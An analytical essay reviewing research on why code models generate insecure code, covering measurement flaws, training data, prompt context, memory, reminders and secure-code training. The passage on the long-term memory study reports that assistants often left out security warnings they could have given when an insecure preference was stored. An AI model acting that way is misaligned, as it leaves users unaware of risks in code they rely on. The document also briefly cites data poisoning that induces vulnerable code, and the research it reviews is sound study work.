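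The factor of 136 is a difference of less than 3 percent per token when spread over 187 tokens. The ratio compares two exact texts, and the model would practically never write either one word for word, since a log-probability of −300 is a probability of about 1 in 10¹³⁰. There are countless other ways to write the function, so the ratio does not imply that the model would write vulnerable code 136 times as often as secure code.

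### How much of the 92 percent is length?

The NumPy pair is unusual because most patches add code. On average, the patched version was 71 to 136 tokens longer, depending on the model's tokenizer. Each extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below one. Even if a model gave each added token a 50 percent chance, 71 of them would lower the natural log of the probability by about 49.

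Melo and colleagues measured gaps of about that size. Their loss roughly equals how far the patched version's log-probability falls below the vulnerable version's, and it is close to zero when the patched version is more probable. For the 12 most prominent flaw types, the average loss ranged from 30 to 88. Mellum-4B, the model with the largest difference in length, also had the highest average loss.

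Total log-probability was one of three measures in the study. The second was perplexity, which adjusts for length by averaging over tokens. The third was entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. The table gives the share of pairs in which each measure favoured the secure version:

| Model | Perplexity | Entropy | Total log-probability | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
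| CodeLlama-7B | 75.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 8.9% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 16.3% | 9.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 74.6% | 76.4% | 15.5% | 8.2% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 74.4% | 76.2% | 16.1% | 8.5% |
| Mellum-4B | 72.5% | 72.4% | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 75.9% | 75.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |

The headline figure of 92 percent, from the last column, counts every case where at least one of the three measures favoured the vulnerable version. Melo and colleagues call a model "fully aligned" on a pair if none of them did, which was true in about 8 percent of cases. In 60 percent of all cases, perplexity and entropy favoured the secure code and only the total favoured the vulnerable code. All three favoured the vulnerable code in 13.7 percent. The same data could therefore support a headline of 14 percent or 92 percent, depending on whether all three measures or at least one must favour the vulnerable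 code.

In another collection of vulnerable and patched code, the patched version is longer in 87.5 percent of pairs, according to *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026). Always picking the shorter version would therefore find the vulnerable code in the same share of pairs. Total log-probability favoured the vulnerable version in about 84 percent of Melo and colleagues' pairs, which is close to what picking by length might achieve.

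Melo and colleagues reply that length does not explain the effect. For CodeLlama-7B, they found a correlation of only −0.078 between the number of tokens a patch added and whether the model ranked the secure version higher. But this test can easily miss an effect of length. If adding 10 tokens is already enough to make the model rank the secure version lower, adding 200 can't change the result further, so the correlation may be weak even if length determines almost every ranking. Comparing only pairs of equal length, or looking at patches that remove code, would be more informative. The paper lists sensitivity to length among its limitations.

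They also defend the total by claiming that it determines what the model will write under greedy decoding, which is incorrect because greedy decoding compares next tokens, not whole texts. Suppose a secure function is the insecure one plus a check of 20 tokens. The model starts the check with a probability of 60 percent, then gives each of its 20 tokens a probability of 80 percent, and gives the rest of the function the same probability either way. The exact secure text then has a relative probability of 0.6 × 0.8²⁰, or about 0.007, against 0.4 for the insecure text. The insecure text is about 58 times as likely in total, yet greedy decoding would write the check every time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would start a check 60 percent of the time, though not always with the same wording.

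Perplexity is also a biased measure of security. Added code often contains predictable tokens, such as closing brackets and recently used variable names, which lower average perplexity whatever the code does. The 75 percent figure in favour of secure code may therefore be too high. For SQL injection, CodeLlama-13B's perplexity was much lower on average for the patched code, but the patched version had the higher total probability in only 14 percent of pairs.

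The one-statement bugs in Al-Kaswan and colleagues' study reduce this problem because the buggy and fixed versions are closer in length. When StarCoder2-7B's training data contained neither version, the fix had the lower perplexity in 57 percent of pairs. The figure was 62 percent when the data contained only the fix and 44 percent when it contained only the bug. When versions were instead compared by the probability of their least likely token, the fix scored better in 68 to 78 percent of pairs across all groups. Yet the same model generated the bug more often than the fix. Scoring two finished versions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the code a model generates.

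The evidence from Melo and colleagues is also limited to older, small models. The six models date from 2023 to 2025, and the researchers ran them with compressed weights, which makes the probabilities slightly less accurate. They chose base models to isolate the effect of pretraining, and because companies seldom reveal the token probabilities of closed models. Current commercial models are far larger and go through much more reinforcement learning, which can raise or lower these probabilities.

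## What happens when the training data or the surrounding code is changed?

The frequency argument holds that models write insecure code because their training text contains so much of it. Pearce and colleagues called it "certain" that Copilot had learned from exploitable code, given how much unvetted code it had processed. They are probably right, but the 40 percent flaw rate they measured does not show how many of the flaws came from that code. A model might also write a joined string because it cannot work out what an attacker could do, or because the request left out a relevant fact. Either could produce a high flaw rate even with clean training data.

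Comparing flaws that a model saw in training with flaws it did not see helps a little, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that models repeated bugs most often when the training data contained only the buggy version. Those bugs had also lasted the longest, an average of 14,152 commits (saved changes to a project) before being fixed. Where the data contained neither version, the average was 4,735. A bug that programmers overlook for years has more time to get into a training set. It may also look more natural, which would make a model more likely to write it even without having seen it in training.

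An intervention changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Researchers can train two models on data that differs only in how much insecure code it contains, or give one model two prompts that differ only in the surrounding code. Changing the prompt takes much less compute, but it only tests how a model uses its context, not where its habits came from.

### Filtering the training data

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, tested the effect of filtering insecure code out of a model's training data. They used Bandit, a free static analysis tool, to scan 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of GitHub functions paired with descriptions. Bandit flagged 6,965, about 6 percent, for problems such as outdated cryptography, passwords written into the code and SQL queries built from strings. They then trained one model on all the functions and another on the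 106,846 that Bandit had not flagged. Both models started from CodeT5, a 2021 model whose largest version has 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

The test had five requests: encrypt a string, check whether a user exists in a database, run a shell command, evaluate an expression and load data from a file. Xia and Alalfi sent each request three times, but each model gave the same answer to a request every time, which left only five answers per model to compare.

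The two models' results differed only on the database request. The model trained on everything pasted the username into the query, like version A of the balance lookup. The model trained on filtered code used question marks as placeholders, like version B, although it repeated the condition on the username about ten times and the query needed correcting. For loading a file, both models chose a safe format. Xia and Alalfi rated both answers correct and secure, even though the unfiltered model's printed code reads the file into one variable and returns a different one. The other three answers from each model did not perform the requested task. When asked to run a shell command, for example, the unfiltered model repeated one check 54 times and never ran anything.

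The case for filtering therefore rests on a single query. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence "weak but supporting", which seems fair. The difference is what we would expect if the frequency argument were right, but it could also be due to chance, because there was only one training run of each kind. They also conclude that filtering did not make the code less correct, but only one of the five answers from each model counted as correct, so there was very little room for a decline.

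The filter was also applied only after CodeT5 had been pretrained on public code, including CodeSearchNet, so the "filtered" model had probably already seen many of the removed functions. If the two models had behaved identically, that would have been only weak evidence against the training-data explanation.

Bandit limits what such an experiment can test. It searches for known suspicious constructs, and here it examined one function at a time, so it cannot detect that a function lacks a permission check or receives tainted input from another part of the program. It also flags some harmless code, and nobody reviewed the 6,965 functions by hand. A larger experiment of this kind could show whether removing recognisable flaws from the data makes models write fewer of them, but missing checks would remain in both sets of data.

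*Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which deliberately poisoning the training data made models much more likely to write vulnerable code. Training data can therefore cause insecure code, but this result does not show how much of the problem it explains when no one has poisoned the data.

Training data might also affect security without containing any code. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trained two open models further on 2,000 online comments, either toxic or harmless, and then had them solve short Python exercises. They report that both kinds of comment made the code more vulnerable, toxic ones more so. For the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the reported vulnerability rate after one pass through the data was 18.4 percent with toxic comments and 14.9 percent with harmless ones. Each figure is the sum of two rates,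 one from Bandit and one from Pylint, a general checker for programming errors. Bandit's rate was lower after the toxic comments (0.95 percent against 1.20), so the whole difference came from Pylint. This comparison therefore does not show that toxic comments made the code less secure than harmless ones did, though they may have made it sloppier.

### Continuing code that led to a mistake

Most early studies looked at how models continue existing code, without changing their training. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Mark Chen and colleagues introduced Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of Copilot, and found that it wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a paper about tasks on which larger models do worse, notes that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code after buggy prompts than smaller versions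 did, but had a wider gap between their results on buggy and clean prompts. It explains this as imitation, since buggy code in the training text probably tends to be followed by more buggy code, and a model that predicts the text well will continue in the same way.

The Codex paper treats the model's worse performance after buggy prompts as misalignment, meaning that the model could have done what the user wanted and did not. The evidence is that the same model did better with a clean prompt. But a bug in the prompt may also make the task harder to understand, which would lower the score even if the model were not imitating the bug. The widening gap between scores on clean and buggy prompts is ambiguous too. A small model that fails nearly every task cannot do much worse after a buggy prompt, so the gap would tend to grow with ability whatever the cause.

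*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on the 16,899 one-statement Java bugs that Al-Kaswan and colleagues later checked against training data. The researchers gave each model the code that came before the bug and compared its continuation with the original mistake and with the fix. The largest version of Codex reproduced the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times. In the other 60 percent of cases it matched neither. The researchers inspected 401 of those by hand and found that about 90 percent were wrong.

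They then inserted a comment near the faulty line. Another model wrote the comment automatically, either from the fixed code or from the buggy code:

| Comment in the prompt | Bug | Fix | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 |
| Written from the fixed code | 5,329 | 5,149 | 6,421 |
| Written from the buggy code | 6,072 | 3,880 | 6,947 |

Even comments based on the buggy code improved the ratio of bugs to fixes, from 1.96 to 1.56. Jesse and colleagues suggest that merely having a relevant comment pushes the model towards better code. Another possible explanation is that the buggy and fixed statements usually differ in one small detail, so a description of either helps the model produce both. That would raise the counts of both bugs and fixes, and both did rise, with bugs up by more than a third. Comments written from the fixed code might also reveal the fix, so their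 larger effect does not mean that ordinary comments would help as much.

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, ran a similar test on security flaws. They chose 153 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, cut each file off just before the flaw and accepted Copilot's top suggestion. Copilot repeated the flaw in 51 cases (33.3 percent) and matched the eventual fix in 39 (25.5 percent). The other 63 suggestions matched neither, and the researchers did not check them for other flaws.

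The results varied with the type of flaw. For improper input validation (CWE-20), whenever Copilot's suggestion matched either the flawed or the fixed code, it matched the flawed code. In one example, the prompt ended where the flawed code was missing a line, and Copilot continued with the next line of the flawed code. For integer overflows and null pointer errors, which the researchers consider easier to avoid, Copilot matched the fix more often than the flaw. It also did better on recent vulnerabilities, matching the fix in 16 percent of cases published in 2017 and 41 percent of those from 2019, while the share of repeated flaws stayed at about a third. The researchers could not see Copilot's training data, so they could not tell whether it had memorised some of the fixes.

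Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, because it avoided many mistakes that people had made. The comparison is unfair to the humans because the sample includes only cases where a person made a mistake. The human failure rate is therefore 100 percent by construction, and almost any other programmer would look better. A fair test would also include places where people wrote safe code, to see how often Copilot added a flaw.

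The two-to-one ratio for Codex comes from the same selected bugs as Al-Kaswan and colleagues' results, so it does not support the opposite conclusion either. Apart from the experiment with comments, neither study compares a risky context with a safe one. They show that models from 2021 and 2022 often repeated known human mistakes, but not that the surrounding code caused this. Unlike current models, Codex was trained only to predict the next token, so the exact rates are now mainly of historical interest.

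### Showing a newer model one insecure example

Wu, Li and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on newer models. They sampled 200 short C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities, covering 75 CWE types, and showed each model either the vulnerable version or the patched one. The model then had to write a function for a different problem in the same programming style. A language model judged whether the new function contained the same type of flaw as the original.

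The six models included GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the judge found the flaw in 48.7 percent of the functions written after a vulnerable example and 45.4 percent of those written after a patched one. The difference ranged from 1.0 percentage points for GPT-4o to 5.5 for Gemini, and was not statistically significant for any model. Three other prompts, including one that told the model to follow the example's patterns exactly, gave similar results. The paper concludes that modern models are resilient against picking up vulnerabilities from a single example.

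That conclusion is stronger than the data support. With 200 functions in each group, the test would miss a real difference of 10 percentage points about half the time. All six models also wrote slightly more flawed code after the vulnerable example, which is consistent with a small effect. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It reports that each model, on average, produced 47.8 flaws only after the vulnerable example and 31.2 only after the patched one. Across 200 functions, that is a difference of about 8 percentage points, rather than the 3 the paper reports.

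The judge's errors may also have obscured some of the effect. In another of the paper's tests, language models scored only 0.61 to 0.66 at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones, where guessing would score about 0.5. That test used a different prompt, so the judge here may have been better. But if it classified 64 percent of the vulnerable code and 64 percent of the safe code correctly, a real gap of 12 points would be measured as about 3 points.

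The prompts also differed very little. A vulnerable function and its patched version are often identical except for a line or two, and the model had to write something unrelated. The experiment therefore tests whether one small detail carries over to a new problem, not what happens when a model extends a large project full of insecure code, which is closer to what coding agents do. Every prompt in the study also included an example, so the similar rates do not show whether secure examples help.

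### Storing a preference for insecure code

Some assistants have a long-term memory that keeps notes about the user between conversations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied what happens when a developer asks for something insecure while debugging and the assistant remembers it. They tested ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Grok 4.2 on 194 tasks in five languages. For each task, they took a known insecure solution, identified what made it insecure and told the assistant to remember that the user preferred doing it that way "for ease of debugging". Then, in a separate session, they requested code for the task without mentioning the preference.

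In one task, ChatGPT had to compare a certificate with a known hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. It used SHA-256, a modern method, but switched to SHA-1 when the stored preference was present. SHA-1 is no longer safe for this purpose because researchers have found two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

Stored preferences raised the average vulnerability rate for every assistant in every language, by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. On the Python tasks, the increase was 13.8 points for ChatGPT, 11.3 for Gemini, 4.7 for Grok and 2.7 for Qwen. Rates were already about 60 percent without a preference, because the benchmark uses tasks where a flaw is likely. Adding up to 14 harmless preferences, such as a naming style, did not weaken the effect on ChatGPT.

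The design is close to a worst case, because each preference matched the flaw that the task was meant to expose, whereas most stored preferences would be irrelevant to the next task. Still, these preferences also affected reworded versions of the same request, and a general preference for running text as code could affect many programs.

The researchers also put the same words directly into the prompt. This raised the share of vulnerable answers by 7.0 to 8.3 percentage points, compared with 11.0 for ChatGPT and 15.3 for Gemini when the words were in memory. For ChatGPT, the difference between memory and prompt is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the effect may therefore come from the instruction itself rather than from its being in memory.

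### Do the results conflict?

A vulnerable C or C++ example made little measurable difference to GPT-4o's flaw rate, raising it by 1 point, while a stored preference for an insecure method raised it by about 11 points on C tasks. Both studies tested GPT-4o, so the age of the models can't explain the gap. The tasks and detection methods differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the requests differed even more. The example contained a flaw that nobody pointed out, and the model could write its new function without it. With the preference, the model was told to use a named insecure method.

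When a model is instead continuing a file, the best prediction is whatever the programmer would have written next, including mistakes. A newer model trained to follow instructions may treat a function in its prompt as material for a task rather than as text to continue. This could explain why the vulnerable example had so little effect, but it remains a guess because none of these studies tested the same current model on all three tasks.

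If models simply imitated whatever code was in front of them, the vulnerable example should have had a visible effect. It had none, which is some evidence against this crude form of pattern matching, though weak for the reasons above. The preference study provides little evidence about imitation, because a human programmer who knew that a client wanted SHA-1 might also use it while understanding the risk.

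The assistants' warnings suggest that they often detected the risk. When the insecure preference was part of the request, ChatGPT warned about security in 67 percent of its vulnerable answers and Gemini in 58 percent. When the same preference was in memory, the figures were only 28 and 15 percent, so the assistants usually left out a warning they could have given.

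## Do models lack security knowledge or fail to use it?

Even an assistant that can warn about a risk often writes insecure code when the request does not mention security. The model may not know about the flaw, or it may have the knowledge but not apply it while writing. Reminding it to write secure code or asking it to check its work should help in the second case but make little difference in the first.

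These predictions do not perfectly separate the two explanations. A detailed reminder can supply knowledge as well as prompt the model to use it, and a vague one can fail because the model does not work out which of hundreds of flaws is relevant. A model may also know a rule such as "validate input" without knowing what to check in a particular program. Some flaws fit neither explanation because they depend on a fact that the request leaves out, such as who may see which records.

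### What models know about secure coding

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation*, tested models' security knowledge separately from the code they write. They had a language model turn 456 published secure-coding rules into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions covered what a rule says, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it and when it is relevant. They tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, Qwen2.5-14B and two versions of Qwen with extra security training. Average scores ranged from 86 to 97 percent, depending on the model and the source of the rules. For C and C++, the models did worst on questions about why breaking a rule is dangerous.

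The same models then wrote code for BaxBench and for CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks in five languages with tests for both functionality and security. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote working, secure code for 60.5 percent of the CWEval tasks and 34.2 percent of the BaxBench tasks. For Qwen, the figures were 41.2 and 3.8 percent. Across all the models and methods in the study, CWEval scores averaged 48 points below the quiz scores, and BaxBench scores averaged 73 points below them.

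The size of that gap does not mean much. Many of the quiz questions have only two or three answers, so guessing earns a fair score, while a program that fails for any reason earns nothing. On BaxBench, 87 percent of Qwen's programs did not work, which is weak evidence about its grasp of security. It is better to compare the quiz score with the share of working programs that were secure. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval, that share was 71 percent, still well below its quiz score, so the model often knew the relevant principle and wrote insecure code anyway.

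In other cases the model applied the principle incorrectly. One task was to put a user's text into the header of a web response, where a line break would let an outsider add their own headers. One of the security-trained Qwen models validated the text only by checking that it was valid UTF-8, a standard character encoding. Line breaks are valid UTF-8, so the check did not block them. The model had learned to validate user input but apparently not why, so it is hard to say whether it lacked security knowledge or failed to use it.

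Security knowledge seems to matter. Across ten models, those with higher quiz scores tended to write more working, secure programs on CWEval (a rank correlation of 0.71). *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) found that models that were worse at classifying vulnerabilities also wrote more of them. But a more capable model will probably both know more about security and write safer code, so these correlations do not show that the knowledge itself makes the code safer.

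### Do security reminders help?

Blain and Noiseux (2026) found in *Broken by Default* that reminders barely help. They sent each of seven models 500 requests for security-sensitive code and scanned the resulting 3,500 programs with their own tool, COBALT. It flagged 55.8 percent of them, with rates ranging from 48.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4 percent for GPT-4o. In 1,055 cases, the constraint solver Z3 also found a specific value that would trigger the flaw. The rest of the flagged programs only matched a suspicious pattern. Even the solver's findings show only that a calculation can go wrong for some value, but not that an attacker could supply it.

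Blain and Noiseux tested reminders on a smaller, earlier set of 50 requests and five models. They told the models to follow security best practice and to guard against integer overflow, where a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. The share of flagged programs fell from 64.8 to 60.8 percent. Mistral Large improved by 12 points, while Llama 3.3 got 2 points worse. Flaws in memory allocation hardly changed, even though many of them come from integer overflow, which the reminder mentioned. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the insecure patterns are too deeply ingrained for instructions to override.

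The overall change was ten programs out of 250, so the test cannot distinguish a useless reminder from a moderately useful one. Other studies have found larger effects for some models. In Patir and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's share of working, secure programs on CWEval rose from 60.5 to 72.3 percent with a general security reminder. Twenty tasks went from failing the security test to passing it, and six went from passing to failing. Qwen2.5-14B improved by less than two percentage points. On BaxBench, too, general reminders made a clear difference only for reasoning models.

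However, a general reminder does not always help reasoning models. Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, tested one on four open reasoning models. On CWEval, the share of working, secure programs rose from 48.2 to 54.1 percent for QwQ 32B but fell from 46.9 to 41.8 percent for a Qwen model of the same size.

One of their examples suggests why such reminders are unreliable. Asked to produce a welcome message containing a username for display on a web page, QwQ inserted the name unchanged, which allows cross-site scripting. With a reminder, its reasoning turned to security, but it only stripped the spaces from around the name because it had not connected the general instruction to the specific flaw.

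The researchers also searched QwQ's reasoning on CWEval for security terms. Without a reminder, 45.5 percent of its reasoning texts contained a word from a broad list that included "attack" and "validation", and 14.5 percent contained a term for the relevant flaw. The general reminder raised these figures to 67.7 and 21.7 percent, so most of the texts still didn't mention the relevant flaw.

A more structured prompt worked better. It told the model to list the CWE types that might apply to the task, draft the code, and then revise it to address each type. QwQ's share of working, secure programs rose to 60.7 percent. The prompt did not reveal which flaw the task was meant to expose, so QwQ must have supplied that knowledge itself. This is good evidence that QwQ wrote some of its insecure code because it failed to use knowledge it had. The other three models gained only 1 to 6 points, though,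 and the prompt did not raise QwQ's score on BaxBench.

### Can models find the flaws in their own code?

Blain and Noiseux also had models review programs that the models had written. All 89 programs contained a flaw that the solver had confirmed, and the models identified 70 of them (78.7 percent) as vulnerable. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own programs, and GPT-4o flagged 12 of its 18. Blain and Noiseux describe this as an asymmetry between writing and reviewing, in which models have the knowledge but do not apply it when they write.

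But the review set contained no safe programs. A model that labeled every program vulnerable would have scored 100 percent, so interpreting the result requires a false-alarm rate. The score counts programs identified as vulnerable, so a model may also have received credit for naming the wrong flaw.

It also doesn't make sense to compare the 78.7 percent with the 55.8 percent of programs flagged in the main test. The two figures come from different sets of programs and partly different models, and they measure different things, because the review set contained only programs the model had got wrong.

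The choice of models also limits the study. Blain and Noiseux left stronger models such as Claude Opus for future work, but predicted that the findings would hold for them. In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) found that 6 percent of Claude Opus 5's working programs and 8 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed their security tests, compared with 24 to 60 percent for open-weight models. The tasks were different, but these results make it doubtful that the high rates in *Broken by Default* apply to the best models. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company behind COBALT, so they have a commercial interest in finding that generated code is insecure and that other tools miss the flaws.

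Studies that include safe code suggest that false alarms are a serious problem. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that language models reviewing generated code had a false-positive rate of nearly 50 percent. In one case, a model reported a logging flaw in a program that did no logging. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that, outside security, models also often rejected programs that met their requirements. If the models in *Broken by Default* also flagged 50 percent of safe programs, the fact that they flagged 79 percent of flawed ones would be much weaker evidence of security knowledge.

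Rahman and colleagues avoid this problem by making the reviewer choose between programs written for the same task. Flagging everything is no help there. Their method shows a finished program to a language model twice, once with an instruction to review its security and once to review its style. Each time, it measures how likely the model would be to copy each token of the program unchanged. The score for a token is

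log p(token | style review) − log p(token | security review)

A high score means that the security review in particular makes the model more likely to write something else. In one example, a program ran a user's arithmetic as code, like the unsafe calculators in BaxBench. At the token where this happened, the model gave the program's own choice a 51 percent chance under the style review and less than 1 percent under the security review, where it predicted a safer way of reading the expression. The method can also detect a missing check, because the score rises where the check should have begun.

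Across 63,684 programs for 899 tasks, the method picked a secure program in 74 percent of the cases where the choice mattered, compared with 54 percent for random choice. In programs with a flaw, it ranked the vulnerable statement first 58 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for chance. When a leading language model acted as judge, it picked secure code in 68 percent of cases, while the method scored 77 percent on the same comparison. A request to review security therefore does draw out real information about flaws, though far from perfectly.

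This does not quite prove that the model that wrote the code had the knowledge, because the model reviewing it can be a different one. But the data does fit a strong habit. For 86 percent of the insecure working programs, every other working program that the same model wrote for the task was insecure too. The task also explained 57 percent of the variation in security, while the choice of model explained 6 percent. Every method of review did poorly on tasks with security tests for requirements that the prompt never stated.

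A model that finds a flaw can also break the program when fixing it. Patir and colleagues had models criticise and improve their own code on CWEval. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the share of working programs that were secure rose from 71 to 96 percent, but the share of all programs that worked fell from 85 to 60 percent, so the share that were both working and secure dropped slightly. In one case, the model switched to a better encryption method, but the rest of the system could not decrypt the data.

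Self-criticism also leaves many flaws in place. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) manually checked 1,080 programs that GPT-4o had written with repeated self-criticism, and rated only 61 percent secure. The scanner CodeQL passed 80 percent of the same programs, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on it. Another approach, used in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), is to ask the model to list possible flaws before it writes the code. According to Livshits, such self-generated hints can reduce vulnerabilities but are often irrelevant or wrong.

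Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) also looked for unused security knowledge inside models. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, they compared the internal activity of six models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, when the models wrote secure and insecure code. The average difference gives a direction in a model's internal space. Adding or subtracting this direction while Llama 3.1 8B completed a database function switched the output between a safe parameterised query and an unsafe query built by joining strings. The model could therefore write the safe version without new training. It is harder to tell from this result whether the direction represents security or just the look of secure code.

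### Training models to consider security unprompted

If the knowledge is there and a good prompt brings it out, training might make the prompt unnecessary. This is the idea behind SecPI, which works in three steps:

1. A language model searches a general collection of Python exercises for those where a solution could plausibly contain a vulnerability. This left 1,327 exercises.
2. A reasoning model, the teacher, solves each one using the structured security prompt described above. The researchers keep its reasoning and its code.
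3. They remove the security prompt and train the target model to produce the same reasoning and code from the plain exercise.

The target model thus learns to respond to an ordinary request as if someone had asked it to think about security. In the main experiments the teacher was DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, so the training could have passed on new knowledge. A smaller experiment used QwQ's own reasoning instead. The table shows QwQ's results on CWEval, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems:

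| QwQ 32B | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 48.2% | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| General reminder | 54.1% | 66.1% | 57.6% |
| Structured prompt | 60.7% | 77.6% | 59.4% |
| Trained on its own reasoning | 56.8% | 74.9% | 55.8% |
| Trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 62.2% | 87.5% | 52.6% |

QwQ gained 8.6 points from training on its own reasoning, even though its only outside source of security knowledge was the general procedure in the prompt. This is the clearest support in these studies for the idea that models have security knowledge they don't use. DeepSeek R1's reasoning added another 5.4 points, which could reflect new knowledge or just better examples of how to reason.

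QwQ also gained 7.6 points when the researchers trained it on practical exercises with no security relevance, again with DeepSeek R1 as the teacher, reasoning about security. These exercises had few flaws to teach, so QwQ must largely have learned to look for flaws. The training was less effective when the researchers told the teacher which flaw to avoid. According to Wang and colleagues, the teacher then skipped the search for possible flaws, and the target model never learned to search for them.

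The gains came with some loss of coding ability. QwQ's LiveCodeBench score fell by 6.8 points, though two of the other three models improved slightly. The figures in the table imply that the share of working programs on CWEval fell for all four models, with QwQ's dropping from about 84 to 71 percent. The overall CWEval score rose because many more of the programs that did work were secure. On BaxBench the gain was smaller, from 18.4 to 22.0 percent, after the researchers had first trained the model on that benchmark's format.

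Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, changed the model's weights more directly. They used 803 pairs of secure and vulnerable programs, covering nine types of flaw, to train one copy of a model to prefer the secure version and another to prefer the vulnerable one. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives two lists of changes, called task vectors. They then combined these with the original weights W:

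new weights = W + (secure changes) − 1.5 × (vulnerable changes)

The new model moves towards the secure copy and away from the vulnerable one. The researchers tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters on 17 tasks involving the nine types of flaw. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points. The share of working programs fell for three models, by at most 3.6 points. The researchers checked security with CodeQL, which may have missed some flaws.

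In an earlier comparison, *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that such training can work well for some flaws and hardly at all for others. They trained eight older models on about 140,000 Python programs that had passed three scanners. Of the seven methods they compared, the best was prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns artificial tokens to place before every request. Prompt tuning and the similar prefix tuning reduced injection flaws in SQL and system commands by about 92 percent, but had little effect on path traversal, where an outsider reaches files they should not, or on passwords written into the code.

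For the largest model, CodeGen2 16B, prompt tuning raised the share of programs that compiled and passed the scanners from 67 to 81 percent. According to the paper, these figures combine six temperature settings, but its separate results for those settings average 62 and 71 percent, so the true gain may be nearer 9 points than 14. Scores on HumanEval, a test of general programming, did not fall. Programs written for the security tasks could still be broken, though, because the researchers checked their function only by reviewing a sample of 200.

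### Does the training carry over to new kinds of flaw?

If training a model to avoid SQL injection makes only its database code more secure, the model may just have learned a better template. Fewer flaws of a different kind would suggest that it learned something more general.

SecPI provides the strongest evidence of this. Its training exercises were all in Python, yet all four models improved on the CWEval tasks in other languages, by 4.5 to 14.0 points. In another experiment, Hao Wang and colleagues trained QwQ only on injection exercises, and it improved on memory safety. Training it only on memory safety also improved its results on injection. The size of the memory safety gain is uncertain because the summary gives 9.9 points and the table 8.9. The table also lists higher scores for "working and secure" than for the secure share of working programs, which is impossible, so its rows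 are probably swapped.

Injection and memory-safety flaws need very different defences. Preventing injection usually means keeping outside text separate from commands, while memory safety often means checking sizes and limits. So copying a familiar fix, even with a few words changed, cannot explain the improvement. More likely, QwQ learned a general routine of checking for possible flaws before writing the code.

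The task-vector results are less convincing. On tasks that tested for four types of flaw missing from the training pairs, all six models wrote more programs that were both working and secure, with gains of 2.0 to 39.1 percentage points. But the largest gain, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, came with a rise of the same size in the share of programs that worked. The secure share of its working programs rose only from 88 to 94 percent, and for one StarCoder2 model that share fell from 98 to 81 percent. The test had only 12 tasks, so each accounts for more than 8 percentage points of a model's score.

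Some of the "unseen" flaws were also closely related to the trained ones. The training pairs covered reading and writing outside the bounds of an array, and the unseen types included buffer overflow, a broader category that contains both. One unseen task was to return the value at an array position chosen by the user, which is almost the same as a task in the main test, so a model could do well on it by interpolation. The Java results from Lee and colleagues do not rule this out, because they also trained on Java programs.

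Even SecPI held out flaws only from the last stage of training. QwQ's pretraining data almost certainly covered memory safety, so the new routine may simply have led the model to recall a standard defence. A general habit of looking for flaws is more than a template for one kind of query, but it doesn't show that the model can work out a flaw that was absent from its training data. Testing that would require a library or a set of security rules invented after the model's training, where the safe choice follows from how the code works and can't be copied from a familiar example.

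## Why might pattern matching fall short of secure reasoning?

Even after training like SecPI's, a model may only be recalling flaws that people have already described. Skeptics argue that a language model can never do more than this. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training on text teaches a model only the regularities of text, such as which tokens tend to follow which. This is an empirical claim about what training produces.
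2. The regularities of program text do not determine what programs do when they run. This is a conceptual claim, though how much the training data contains besides program text is an empirical matter.
3. Whether a program is secure depends on what it does when an attacker chooses the input. This is conceptual too, and follows from the definition of a vulnerability.
4. A language model therefore cannot reason about security, and can only produce text that resembles the work of people who do.

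Nobody disputes the definition of a vulnerability, so the argument depends on what text can teach and what models learn from it.

### Can a model learn what code does from code alone?

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) presents the best-known argument that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. "Form" here is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. "Meaning" is the relation between form and something outside language, usually what a speaker intends to communicate.

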